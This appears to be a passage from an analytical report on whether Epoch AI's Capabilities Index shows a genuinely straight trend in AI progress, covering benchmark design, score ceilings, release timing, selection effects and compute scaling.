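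Thurstone's older method from 1925, applied to a similar pair of grades 0.8 apart, gave a gain of 0.34. This difference is harmless because the method uses a different unit. The methods disagree more seriously about real pupils. According to Lewis, some show progress slowing with age and others show it speeding up, with little evidence to decide between them. School tests also have far more data than the ECI, often hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, compared with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

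Another test is whether the intervals match people's impressions, as Epoch's word "impressive" suggests. Ho and colleagues tried this with a version of their fit that included older models. An early GPT-3 model scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the second jump was about 60% larger than the first, yet many people had been more impressed by the first. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that the older models' scores are unreliable because they rest on few results. Lewis's explanation is that the fit never guaranteed that its intervals would match anyone's idea of a large or small improvement.

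Combining many benchmarks may still bring the index closer to an interval scale than any single benchmark is. A commenter under Epoch AI's announcement of the index argued that, if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of METR's time horizon, because the ECI uses more data from more varied tests. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is sceptical that distortions mostly cancel out in a large enough collection of tasks. They would not cancel if they pushed most of the hard tests in the same direction.

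The ECI is probably between an ordinal and an interval scale. The 16 points from GPT-4 to o1 almost certainly represent a larger improvement than the three points from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro. But the straightness of the trend depends on a much finer comparison, which is whether 14 points in 2025 were the same amount of progress as 14 points in 2026.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same models

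METR's time horizon forms a steepening curve when plotted in hours, yet Ho and colleagues found that they could estimate it from a model's capability score. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both scores and used the rest to check it:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability in the paper's units, and the horizon is in minutes. The formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. It accounts for 85% of the variation (R²) in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks with enough data usually accounted for less, with a median of 62%.

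Record-setting models gain 0.55 units a year, so the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, every year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55), or 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives "around 5 months", but the correct figure is in a footnote, which shows the calculation and gives about 4. A five-month doubling time corresponds to a gain of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the paper's 95% confidence interval. The top, 0.67, gives 3.4 months.

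The next table starts at GPT-4's level and adds 0.55 units a year. The ECI column uses the conversion of 23.8 points per unit.

| Year | Capability | ECI | Time horizon | Gain in ECI | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 125.0 | 4 minutes | – | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 138.1 | 29 minutes | 13.1 | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 151.2 | 3.6 hours | 13.1 | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 164.3 | 28 hours | 13.1 | 24 hours |

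The same imaginary models show steady progress in the ECI column and exponential growth in the horizon column. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space, the horizon would also be a straight line. By this formula, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 that Epoch gave when it launched the index.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found a similar relation in later data. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. It took the scores from a plot in Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models. A fit of the logarithm of the 50% horizon to these scores had an R² above 0.99.

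Lewis explains why the ECI and METR's time horizon fit together so well. Like the ECI, METR uses a logistic curve, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability. In METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of the tasks. The share of tasks solved has risen over time in nearly straight stretches, much like the ECI. The steeply accelerating curve appears when METR converts ability back into minutes.

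The exponential is still real, since the models do complete much longer tasks, but it is unclear whether a task that takes twice as long requires twice the capability. METR's own engineers, for example, did maintenance tasks on METR's code about ten times faster than the outside professionals hired to provide baseline times, and few people would call the engineers ten times as capable. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty.

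He also points out that if capability is proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, because the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. The argument is weaker for the 80% horizon, where the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. Opus 4.6 was also somewhat above the trend. But any quantity that doubles regularly gains more in its latest doubling than in all the time before it.

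Someone who cares about the economic value of AI could accept this consequence, because employers pay for work by the hour. But the horizon seems only weakly linked to useful work. Lewis notes that it rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on their productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

### What a change of scale leaves intact

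Any rescaling of the index that keeps the models in the same order also leaves leads measured in time unchanged. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 about eleven months after GPT-4's release, and that interval is the same whether the models are compared in ECI points or ranks. "Eleven months ahead" is therefore a safer description of a lead than "five points ahead", although it doesn't measure how much better the leading model was.

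The trend is straight in ECI points but not in minutes, and Lewis's argument gives no reason to prefer either scale as a measure of capability. The line can still predict the next ECI score, because that only requires the pattern in the scores to continue. It doesn't show that capability grew at a constant rate.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than straightness or gradual acceleration does. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of about 1.95. The best models just before and just after the break are at nearly the same level, so any smooth rescaling multiplies both slopes there by the same factor. This leaves their ratio unchanged, even if the index is converted to minutes.

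This holds only close to the break. Over longer periods, rescaling alone can create an acceleration. In the table above, the yearly gain in horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, although the pace in ECI points never changes. Only a handful of models set records each year, so an analyst has to estimate the slopes over many months, and over that long a period the choice of scale begins to matter. Epoch interprets a relative change in slope as faster or slower progress, and this is therefore much safer for an abrupt change than for a gradual one.

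A break in the trend is better evidence of a real change in capability if it also appears on another scale. Ho and colleagues compare the break they found with METR's data, in which the doubling time of the horizon may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times. The two breaks are similar in size, which would be hard to explain as an artefact of Epoch's logistic curve alone.

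Lewis suggests instead that both scales have a kink in the same place. Unlike a smooth rescaling, one with a kink can create or remove a break in the trend. Both measures rely on newer tests of multi-step work for the stronger models, and these may separate models more sharply than the older tests did. The same improvement would then produce a larger gain on both scales for the stronger models. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the models may also have improved faster. But if he is right, the ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence of the change in 2024.

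## How new benchmarks and release dates shape the line

Lewis's explanation of the 2024 break is that newer tests separate strong models more sharply than older ones. This is part of a larger problem, which is that the shape of the line can be affected by choices that aren't in the ECI formula. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, and companies choose the release dates that determine where models fall on the chart.

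### Benchmarks that keep pace with the models

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within its range of difficulty, so benchmark writers aim new ones at tasks the best models can almost do. Lewis points out that this makes the tests depend on the models even if no company tunes a model to a test. Epoch AI then chooses among the benchmarks and, according to its *FAQ*, looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It began its own testing with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, partly because models had not yet saturated them.

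In Ho and colleagues' data, the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks rises over time along with the capability of new models. In late 2025 the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models. Epoch AI has kept adding tests since then, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59, compared with 38 in Ho and colleagues' data. Several of the 59 are successors to earlier tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and OSWorld 2.0.

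Epoch AI calls the index "saturation-proof" because it can still compare models after individual benchmarks saturate, but this works only as long as someone keeps writing harder tests in time. The fit also estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty from the same scores, so a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the models.

Lewis describes two ways this could turn uneven progress into a straight line. In the first, progress is stalling, but each year's new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability, so a small improvement still raises the score a lot. In the second, progress is accelerating, but each new benchmark covers a wider range, so a large improvement raises the score only moderately. The invented figures below use the ECI's formula and place each benchmark's difficulty halfway between the abilities of the year's first and last models.

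| Year | Gain if models stall | Benchmark slope | Gain if models accelerate | Benchmark slope | Score on that year's benchmark, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 1 | 1 unit | 1 | 38% to 62% |
| 2 | 0.5 units | 2 | 2 units | 0.5 | 38% to 62% |
| 3 | 0.25 units | 4 | 4 units | 0.25 | 38% to 62% |

The last column shows the same progress every year, even though the stalling models gain 1.75 units over the three years and the accelerating ones gain 7.

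The ECI has some protection against this, because models from different years take some of the same tests. Suppose the second year's models also take the first year's benchmark, on which the best score so far is 62%. By the end of that year, the best score on it will be 73% if progress is stalling and 92% if it is accelerating. The fit can use that difference to estimate how wide the newer benchmark is, and so how much capability a rise from 38% to 62% on it represents.

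This works only if the old benchmark's curve has the assumed shape above 62%. If a quarter of its questions are far harder than the rest, the curve flattens as it approaches 75%, and the accelerating models may also finish the year at 73%. Because the ECI assumes the same S-shape for every benchmark, the fit would put their gain at about 0.5 units when the true gain was 2. If each benchmark could have its own curve, stalling models on narrow tests and accelerating models on wide tests would explain the scores equally well.

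Lewis checked whether the tests have changed in this way and found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Without the penalty on large values in Epoch's fit, the ratio is about 2. Steeper slopes mean narrower tests, so the newer benchmarks look like those in the stalling case.

Many of the newer benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suits reasoning models. Lewis thinks this may have tilted the index towards what these models do best. For example, if Epoch added many hard coding tests, a model that was especially good at coding would score above the earlier trend even if its other abilities had improved at the usual pace.

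Lewis doesn't claim to have proved this. The newer benchmarks may simply be steeper, in which case the fit takes their slopes into account and still gets the capabilities right. The pattern could also come from the data, because most of the results belong to recent models. A benchmark that is much too easy or much too hard for those models has most of its scores near 100% or 0%, which can make its estimated slope too shallow. Lewis also had to look up some of the release dates himself, and he chose the start of 2024 as a convenient dividing line.

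Ho and colleagues checked their method on simulated models that suddenly improve faster, but they kept the simulated benchmarks getting harder at the old, constant rate. Real benchmark writers would probably respond to faster models within months by producing harder, and perhaps broader, tests. The acceleration is therefore easier to detect in the simulation than it would be in real data.

### Ceilings and flawed questions

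The difference between 73% and 92% in the example depends on the upper part of an old benchmark's curve, where scores are least reliable. A record-setting model will score close to 100% on most older tests whatever its exact ability, so its estimated capability depends mainly on the few benchmarks that are still hard. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues suspect, the index may overrate the first models to do well on them, at least until more results are available.

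Flawed questions cause an error in the opposite direction. Some benchmarks contain questions that have a wrong official answer or that nobody could answer as written. Suppose 5% of the questions are flawed and every model loses those points. A model that can solve 99% of the sound questions then scores only 94%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 99% places a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, but a score of 94% places it only 2.75 units above. The loss is much smaller for weaker models.

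| Share of sound questions solved | Score with 5% flawed questions | True position | Estimated position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 76% | 1.39 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 85.5% | 2.20 | 1.77 | 0.42 |
| 99% | 94% | 4.60 | 2.75 | 1.84 |

A model that goes from answering 90% of the sound questions correctly to 99% gains 2.4 units, but its measured gain is only about 1. Undetected flaws therefore make progress near the top of a benchmark look smaller than it is, and could make an accelerating trend look straighter. Most benchmarks in the index have steeper curves than this one, so the loss in ECI points is smaller than the table might suggest. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a rise from 50% to 95% corresponds to about 14 points. The loss in the last row would be about nine points on a test that steep.

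Even nine points is a worst case, for a model with no other scores. In the joint fit, a result on the flat part of one curve has little influence if the model also has results in the middle of others. The risk is greatest for a model near the top of nearly all its tests, and record-setting models are the most likely to be in that position.

Epoch AI corrects for flaws it knows about. It rescales scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100% and, on multiple-choice tests, random guessing counts as zero. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in tier 4, so a raw score of 50% on tiers 1 to 3 counts as 88%. If a model has results on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch uses only the result from the corrected version.

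The correction is very sensitive to the error rate. If 43% of the problems are flawed, a raw score of 54% becomes 95%. If only 40% were flawed, it would become 90%, and the model's estimated position would fall by 0.7 units at a slope of 1. Epoch can't make the correction for a benchmark that nobody has checked. The resulting error becomes large only when models get near the maximum score.

### Training for what the tests measure

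Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritise high scores while their models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure. A less extreme practice, which may affect more models, is to choose training data with a benchmark's tasks in mind but without using the actual test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and treat it as legitimate or at least unavoidable.

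Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 open base models (models not yet trained to be chatbots) with up to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher than older ones on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each kind of task, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

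The researchers could also create the lead artificially by giving the extra training only to older models, which then scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, in which the model's answer is the ending it rates as most probable. They took a clear lead when the researchers made the same questions multiple choice. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice itself.

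This experiment shows that apparent progress can come largely from practice with a type of task. But it compares models at equal computing power, so it isn't evidence against improvement from larger training runs. The models were also small even for their time, and the leading models have since saturated both main tests.

Ho and colleagues looked for a similar effect in newer benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they estimated each model's capability once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were on average 0.12 units higher, or about three ECI points. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, though at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. The difference wasn't statistically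 significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large.

The comparison detects tuning to particular benchmarks better than it detects the broader practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe. If a developer trains a model on thousands of programming tasks, the model's scores will probably rise on all programming benchmarks, including those for which no company has published a result. The gap in scores between the two groups of benchmarks then stays small.

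Training of this kind matters more if the index covers some fields much better than others. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Six of the thirteen tests that Epoch now runs itself are in mathematics, counting both versions of the two FrontierMath sets. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains that computers can easily check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for every correct solution. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

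The same report found a speed-up since 2023 in the ECI, in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics tests, but none in WeirdML, a benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, so no switch from older, less sharp tests to newer ones could create a break. Both explanations fit the result. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so there may have been a break that nobody could detect.

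METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 benchmarks on Epoch's list, so agreement between the time horizon and Epoch's index is slightly weaker evidence than it was when Ho and colleagues compared them.

If developers published only their flattering results, the index probably places early models a little too high, which makes the line slightly too flat. Epoch uses developer-reported scores for 14 of the 59 benchmarks, and 13 of those benchmarks date from 2022 or earlier. They matter most for older models, because the newest models score near the maximum on them.

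### How often companies release models

A ranking is an especially bad measure of the pace of progress, because it goes up every time a new model takes the lead. Lewis imagines that all the other companies give up while Anthropic has a far stronger model, "Claude Cthulhu", ready to release. The top rank rises by one if Anthropic releases it on 1 January 2027 after a six-month gap, but by a hundred if the company reaches the same model on the same day through a hundred small upgrades released over those six months.

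ECI scores don't have this problem, because they come from the models' test results. If Cthulhu is seven points better than the previous leader, the index rises by seven points in both cases. The extra releases only add data points in between.

Release dates can change the slope of the trend if companies gradually lengthen or shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it. A constant delay moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope. But suppose companies at first release models as soon as they finish them, and two years later are waiting two months. The chart then spreads 22 months of progress over 24 months, so a true rate of 14 points a year appears as 12.8.

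### Why records come out too high

Epoch fits its line only to record-setting models, and a model can set a record because it is better, because its measured score is too high, or both. Suppose several equally capable models come out in the same quarter, and their scores have independent, normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest score will exceed the true capability by the following amounts.

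| Number of equal models | Average excess of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points |
| 12 | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 2.9 points |

With twelve models, the record is about 0.9 points higher than with four, even though the models are no better. If the number of models is the same every quarter, all the records are too high by the same amount, which raises the line but doesn't change its slope.

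A growing number of contenders changes the slope, at least for a while. If the number rises gradually from four to twelve a quarter over two years, the record gains an extra 0.45 points a year, about 3% of the usual 14. If the same increase takes six months, it adds 1.8 points a year, about 13%, which an analyst could mistake for a modest acceleration. If the increase happens all at once, the record jumps by 0.9 points and stays higher, as it would after a small level shift.

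This bias could also hide the beginning of a stall. If twelve equally good models came out one after another, the expected record would still rise by 2.4 points between the first and the twelfth. The increases would get smaller, so the chart would flatten gradually.

The assumed error of 1.5 points is plausible. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points, which would raise the difference between four and twelve models to 1.2 points. But the leading models share some of that uncertainty, so the real bias is probably smaller. If Epoch overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, for example, every model that does well on it scores too high, and none gains an advantage over the others.

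Something similar happens within a single model's score, because Epoch keeps the best result across settings such as thinking effort. Recent reasoning models can have several levels of thinking effort, while the models of 2023 had none, so newer models probably have more chances at a lucky result. But part of the gain from greater effort is real, since more thinking often leads to better answers.

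### Four versions of the same data

Epoch AI checked whether release dates or the choice of models affected its conclusions by preparing the data in four ways.

- **Record-setters:** Each point is a record-setting model, as in Epoch's usual trend.
- **Named releases:** The data include the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants and whether or not they set a record.
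- **Daily maximum:** Every day gets the best score available on that day, so the line is flat until the next record and then jumps.
- **Daily interpolation:** Every day gets a value on the straight line between the previous record and the next one.

The choice of which models to include can change the slope of the line. Suppose the best possible model improves by 10 points in the first year and 18 in the second, at a steady rate within each year. Companies release a record-setting model at the start and end of the first year, then one every month. Only the models released at the start, after one year and after two years get a new number. A straight line fitted to all the releases has a different slope from one fitted to only those three.

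| Version of the data | Slope in points a year |
|---|---|
| Record-setters | 14.7 |
| Named releases | 14.0 |
| Daily maximum | 15.9 |
| Daily interpolation | 14.0 |

The true average is 14. The record-setters give a slightly higher slope because thirteen of the fourteen points lie on the steeper part of the path. The daily maximum gives the highest slope because it treats the long gap between the first two releases as a year without progress. Daily interpolation avoids both problems by giving every day the same weight and spreading each gain over the days since the last record. Epoch uses it because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

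Interpolation doesn't remove the bias from lucky records, because it draws the line through the same record scores. Using named releases reduces this bias, since a model stays in the data even if its score is disappointing. But named releases aren't a perfectly neutral sample, because a company can test a model before deciding whether to give it a new version number.

Epoch's main conclusion, that three of its four measures had sped up, held in all four versions of the data. The timing of releases and the selection of record-setters are therefore unlikely to have created the 2024 acceleration. But all four versions use the same capability scores, so comparing them can't reveal a problem with the benchmarks.

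### Which effects could make the line straight

An error can turn uneven progress into a straight line only if it changes with the true pace, lowering the index when models improve faster or raising it when they improve more slowly. Random measurement errors instead scatter the points and raise the records by a point or two, which makes a break harder to date. An uneven release schedule can shift the fitted slope by a few per cent, as in the example, but a curve in the underlying scores would still be visible with daily interpolation.

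Training for the tests makes the line steeper if developers do more of it every year. It would make the line straighter only if they relied on it more whenever general progress slowed. A company with a disappointing new model has a reason to train more for the tests, but Ho and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks is too coarse to show whether this happens. Score ceilings and flawed questions can hide an acceleration until harder tests with enough results replace the saturated ones.

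Benchmark writers are the most likely source of a misleadingly straight line, because they respond directly to the models' progress. Harder tests alone wouldn't produce one, since the fit estimates difficulty. The width of the tests would also have to change in step with the pace of progress, and the ECI's shared curve would have to misestimate that width. Lewis's finding that newer tests have steeper slopes is consistent with narrower tests making slowing progress look faster. But he compares benchmarks from before and after the start of 2024, so his figures are weak evidence on whether tests kept getting narrower during the straight stretch that followed. Writing a benchmark and collecting enough results also takes months, so changes in the tests would lag changes in progress. That lag would probably leave waves in the trend, but the record-setting models are on average less than a point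 from Epoch's line.

WeirdML's index comes from one fixed benchmark, so it offers a partial check on whether the straight line comes from adding new benchmarks. When Epoch compared several curves, a single straight line predicted the WeirdML scores best. This shows that a straight line can appear without any change in the benchmarks, but the result covers one narrow type of programming, and the index still uses a logistic curve to turn scores into capability. Epoch would like to repeat the analysis in other fields, and says the main obstacle is the lack of benchmarks that can measure both early and recent models.

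## Why growing compute and better methods would give a straight line

WeirdML's tasks never change, yet its scores also rise in a straight line, so the cause may be how developers build the models. The best such explanation starts with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and compute grows by the same factor every year, then capability rises by the same amount every year.

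### Exponential compute, linear scores

Ho and colleagues write the relation as

C = k × ln F + b

- C is the model's capability in the paper's units, each worth 23.8 ECI points.
- F is its training compute.
- k determines how much capability rises when compute grows by a given factor.
- b is the quality of the methods, which here means both algorithms and training data. A higher b means that a model needs less compute to reach the same capability.

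Their estimate of k is 0.168. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying compute by five adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, whether the model is small or large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts compute growth for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year. After three years, compute is 125 times as large and has added 0.81 units of capability. Better methods add about 0.30 units a year, bringing the total to 0.57 units a year, compared with a measured slope of 0.55.

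Under this formula, if methods stay the same, compute must grow exponentially to produce steady gains. Ten more ECI points take about twelve times as much compute, and the next ten take another twelvefold increase.

The logarithm also reduces the effect of uneven spending. If compute grew tenfold in some year instead of fivefold, the slope would rise by only a fifth. To double the slope through compute alone, compute would have to grow nearly 150-fold a year. Ordinary differences in how fast companies build data centres would therefore hardly bend the line, which is probably the strongest reason to think the straightness is real.

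The logarithmic relation also appears outside the index. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not among Ho and colleagues' benchmarks. After allowing for developer and release period, they found that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a model's score from 50% to 69%.

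### Why the sum had to come out right

The agreement between 0.57 and 0.55 follows from how the estimate is made, so it doesn't test the explanation. Ho and colleagues have no direct measure of better methods. They subtract k × ln F from each model's capability, call the remainder b, and measure how fast b rises among the leading models. Adding the compute term back must therefore give roughly the original slope. A small gap remains because the fivefold growth figure comes from another source and because they left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual in economics, the part of economic growth left over after counting labour and capital.

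To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but use the same methods. Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The next table combines each family's estimated k with fivefold growth in compute.

| Family | k | Units a year from compute | Units a year from methods | Sum | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
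| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20× (7–50) |

The sum is almost the same in every row, because the methods column contains whatever compute doesn't account for. The last column varies much more, because if compute contributes little, methods must have improved very fast to produce the same rise. With the average k, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the intervals run from no fall to a 50-fold fall.

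Four models per family is very few. In Epoch AI's September table, the version of Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters scores a point lower than the one with 13 billion. No model in the three families scores higher than 129, while the record-setting models since September 2024 score from 137 to 162. Using the same k for both groups assumes that a fivefold increase in compute adds as many points at the top of the scale as lower down, which is doubtful if the steps on the index aren't equal. Ho and colleagues don't know why k is so low for Llama 3.1.

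The formula doesn't explain why b should rise steadily either. A steady rise requires methods to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor every year, and the straight line itself is the main evidence that they do.

### How fast methods have improved

An estimate of how fast methods improve could test this explanation if it didn't come from the index. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, reviews published estimates of how many times less compute is needed each year to reach the same capability, which range from 1.1 to 300. Its own best guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

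Other estimates start from different data:

- Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in their data, or about 3.5-fold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute concerned with AI risk, follows the models that reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's index with the least compute. It arrives at 16 to 60 times a year.
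- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer designs in small training experiments and extrapolates to larger ones. Epoch AI converts the result to 2.2 times a year.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets 2.5 times a year. The main one concerns the compute a model needs to answer questions, not to train.

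The table below turns each figure into a slope, using k = 0.168 and fivefold compute growth.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Units a year from methods | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 0.39 | 0.66 |
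| MIRI | 16–60× | 0.47–0.69 | 0.74–0.96 |

The measured 0.55 is within this range, but so is any slope from about 10 to 23 ECI points a year, so the estimates are compatible with the explanation but too imprecise to support it much.

They differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for matching an existing capability, and the compute needed for that falls faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in their data. At the frontier, by contrast, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. That share may be too high for the industry as a whole, because the best model in their first period is Llama 2 70B, which scores almost 13 ECI points below GPT-4 even though GPT-4 was released earlier.

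The estimated growth rate also depends on statistical assumptions. Epoch AI reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill criticised an earlier Epoch estimate for treating all companies' methods as equally good at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

It is also unclear whether compute and methods are separate causes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that efficiency improved 3,360-fold over about a decade for large training runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for very small ones. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. If new methods help mainly in larger runs, part of the gain that the formula attributes to better methods would disappear if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another reading, in which researchers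 concentrated on methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. On that reading, they might have found other methods if compute had not kept growing.

Methods that favour large runs should make k rise over time. In the Llama results, k was lowest in the newest family, but with only three families, that could easily be chance.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

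In the formula, F is the compute used in a model's final training run. Developers of reasoning models also use compute for reinforcement learning after the main training, and running a model takes more compute when it works on a problem for longer. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data on compute after the main training to estimate a trend, and that none of the estimates it reviews fully captures improvements at this stage.

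If F leaves out some of the compute used, any gain from that compute is counted in b. For example, if a developer lets a model think ten times as long and its score rises, the formula counts the whole gain as better methods. This matters for forecasts because a company can quickly multiply a small reinforcement-learning budget, but not one that is already as large as the budget for its main training run.

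Comparing single models can give absurd results for the same reason. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that a careless analyst could read this as a fivefold improvement in methods every month, or more than 200-million-fold (5¹²) a year.

The missing compute may also explain the biggest problem for the simple account. In February 2026 Epoch AI wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth", yet the ECI record rose from 142.7 to 156.2 in that time, close to the usual rate. If training compute had been flat, better methods would have had to produce the entire gain by cutting the compute needed for a given capability about 30-fold in one year.

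Companies may have moved spending from the main training run to reinforcement learning and longer answers, so that total compute kept growing. This seems more likely than methods speeding up just enough to offset slower compute growth, which would be quite a coincidence. If total compute did keep growing, the logarithmic explanation might still hold for it, but nobody outside the companies can check without public figures.

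### Outside checks on the index

The explanation would be more convincing if the index agreed with measures that don't use its benchmarks. The closest match is METR's time horizon, which Ho and colleagues could predict fairly well from capability scores, but METR's tests mostly involve software and are now part of the index. The division between compute and methods is also similar for the two measures. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for 46% (range 31–71%) of the growth in time horizons, and methods make up 52% of the slope in Ho and colleagues' formula.

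Ho and colleagues also report that their ranking of models broadly matches users' experience. This supports the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Evidence on practical usefulness is less favourable. METR found no consistent gain in software engineers' productivity even as the time horizon rose. This suggests that a steady rise in scores need not bring an equally steady rise in the value of the work, though such results also depend on the tools and the engineers, so they don't prove that the models failed to improve. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Epoch AI thinks that tuning models to benchmarks makes progress look only slightly faster than it is, because models carry some of their skills over to other tasks.

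If the index responds to real improvements, its slope should change when the inputs change. The clearest case is the arrival of reasoning models, which involved a large change in training methods. Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning rises 6.4 points a year, less than half the later rate. Newer tests that suit reasoning models may account for some of the difference.

With k = 0.168, the formula implies that fivefold annual compute growth would add 6.4 points a year. That would account for all of the slower trend, leaving no gains from better methods. But Mertens and colleagues found that methods improved considerably in nearly the same period. Either k is too high for these models, or the compute behind them grew more slowly than fivefold a year.

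### What slower compute growth would do

The formula makes a testable prediction about what would happen if compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year while methods kept improving at the same rate.

- With fivefold growth, the slope is 0.168 × ln 5 + 0.297 = 0.57 units a year.
- With growth of 2.5 times, it is 0.168 × ln 2.5 + 0.297 = 0.45 units a year.

The slope falls from about 13.5 to 10.7 ECI points a year. The best model would be 2.8 points below the old trend after one year and 5.5 points below it after two. With the values of k from the three Llama families, the first-year shortfall would be between 2 and 3.3 points.

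The slowdown would be worse if better methods helped only in larger training runs. If their contribution shrank in proportion to the compute term, the slope would fall to 0.32 units, or less than 8 points a year. Mertens and colleagues also expect that progress at the frontier could slow significantly if compute growth does. But a company short of compute has more reason to look for better methods, and AI systems may help it find them.

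A fair test of the logarithmic explanation would count all the compute, including what companies use for reinforcement learning and answering questions. If that total grew only 2.5-fold a year and the index still gained 14 points, the explanation would be credible only if independent measurements showed that methods were improving faster.

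## How to test whether the slope has changed

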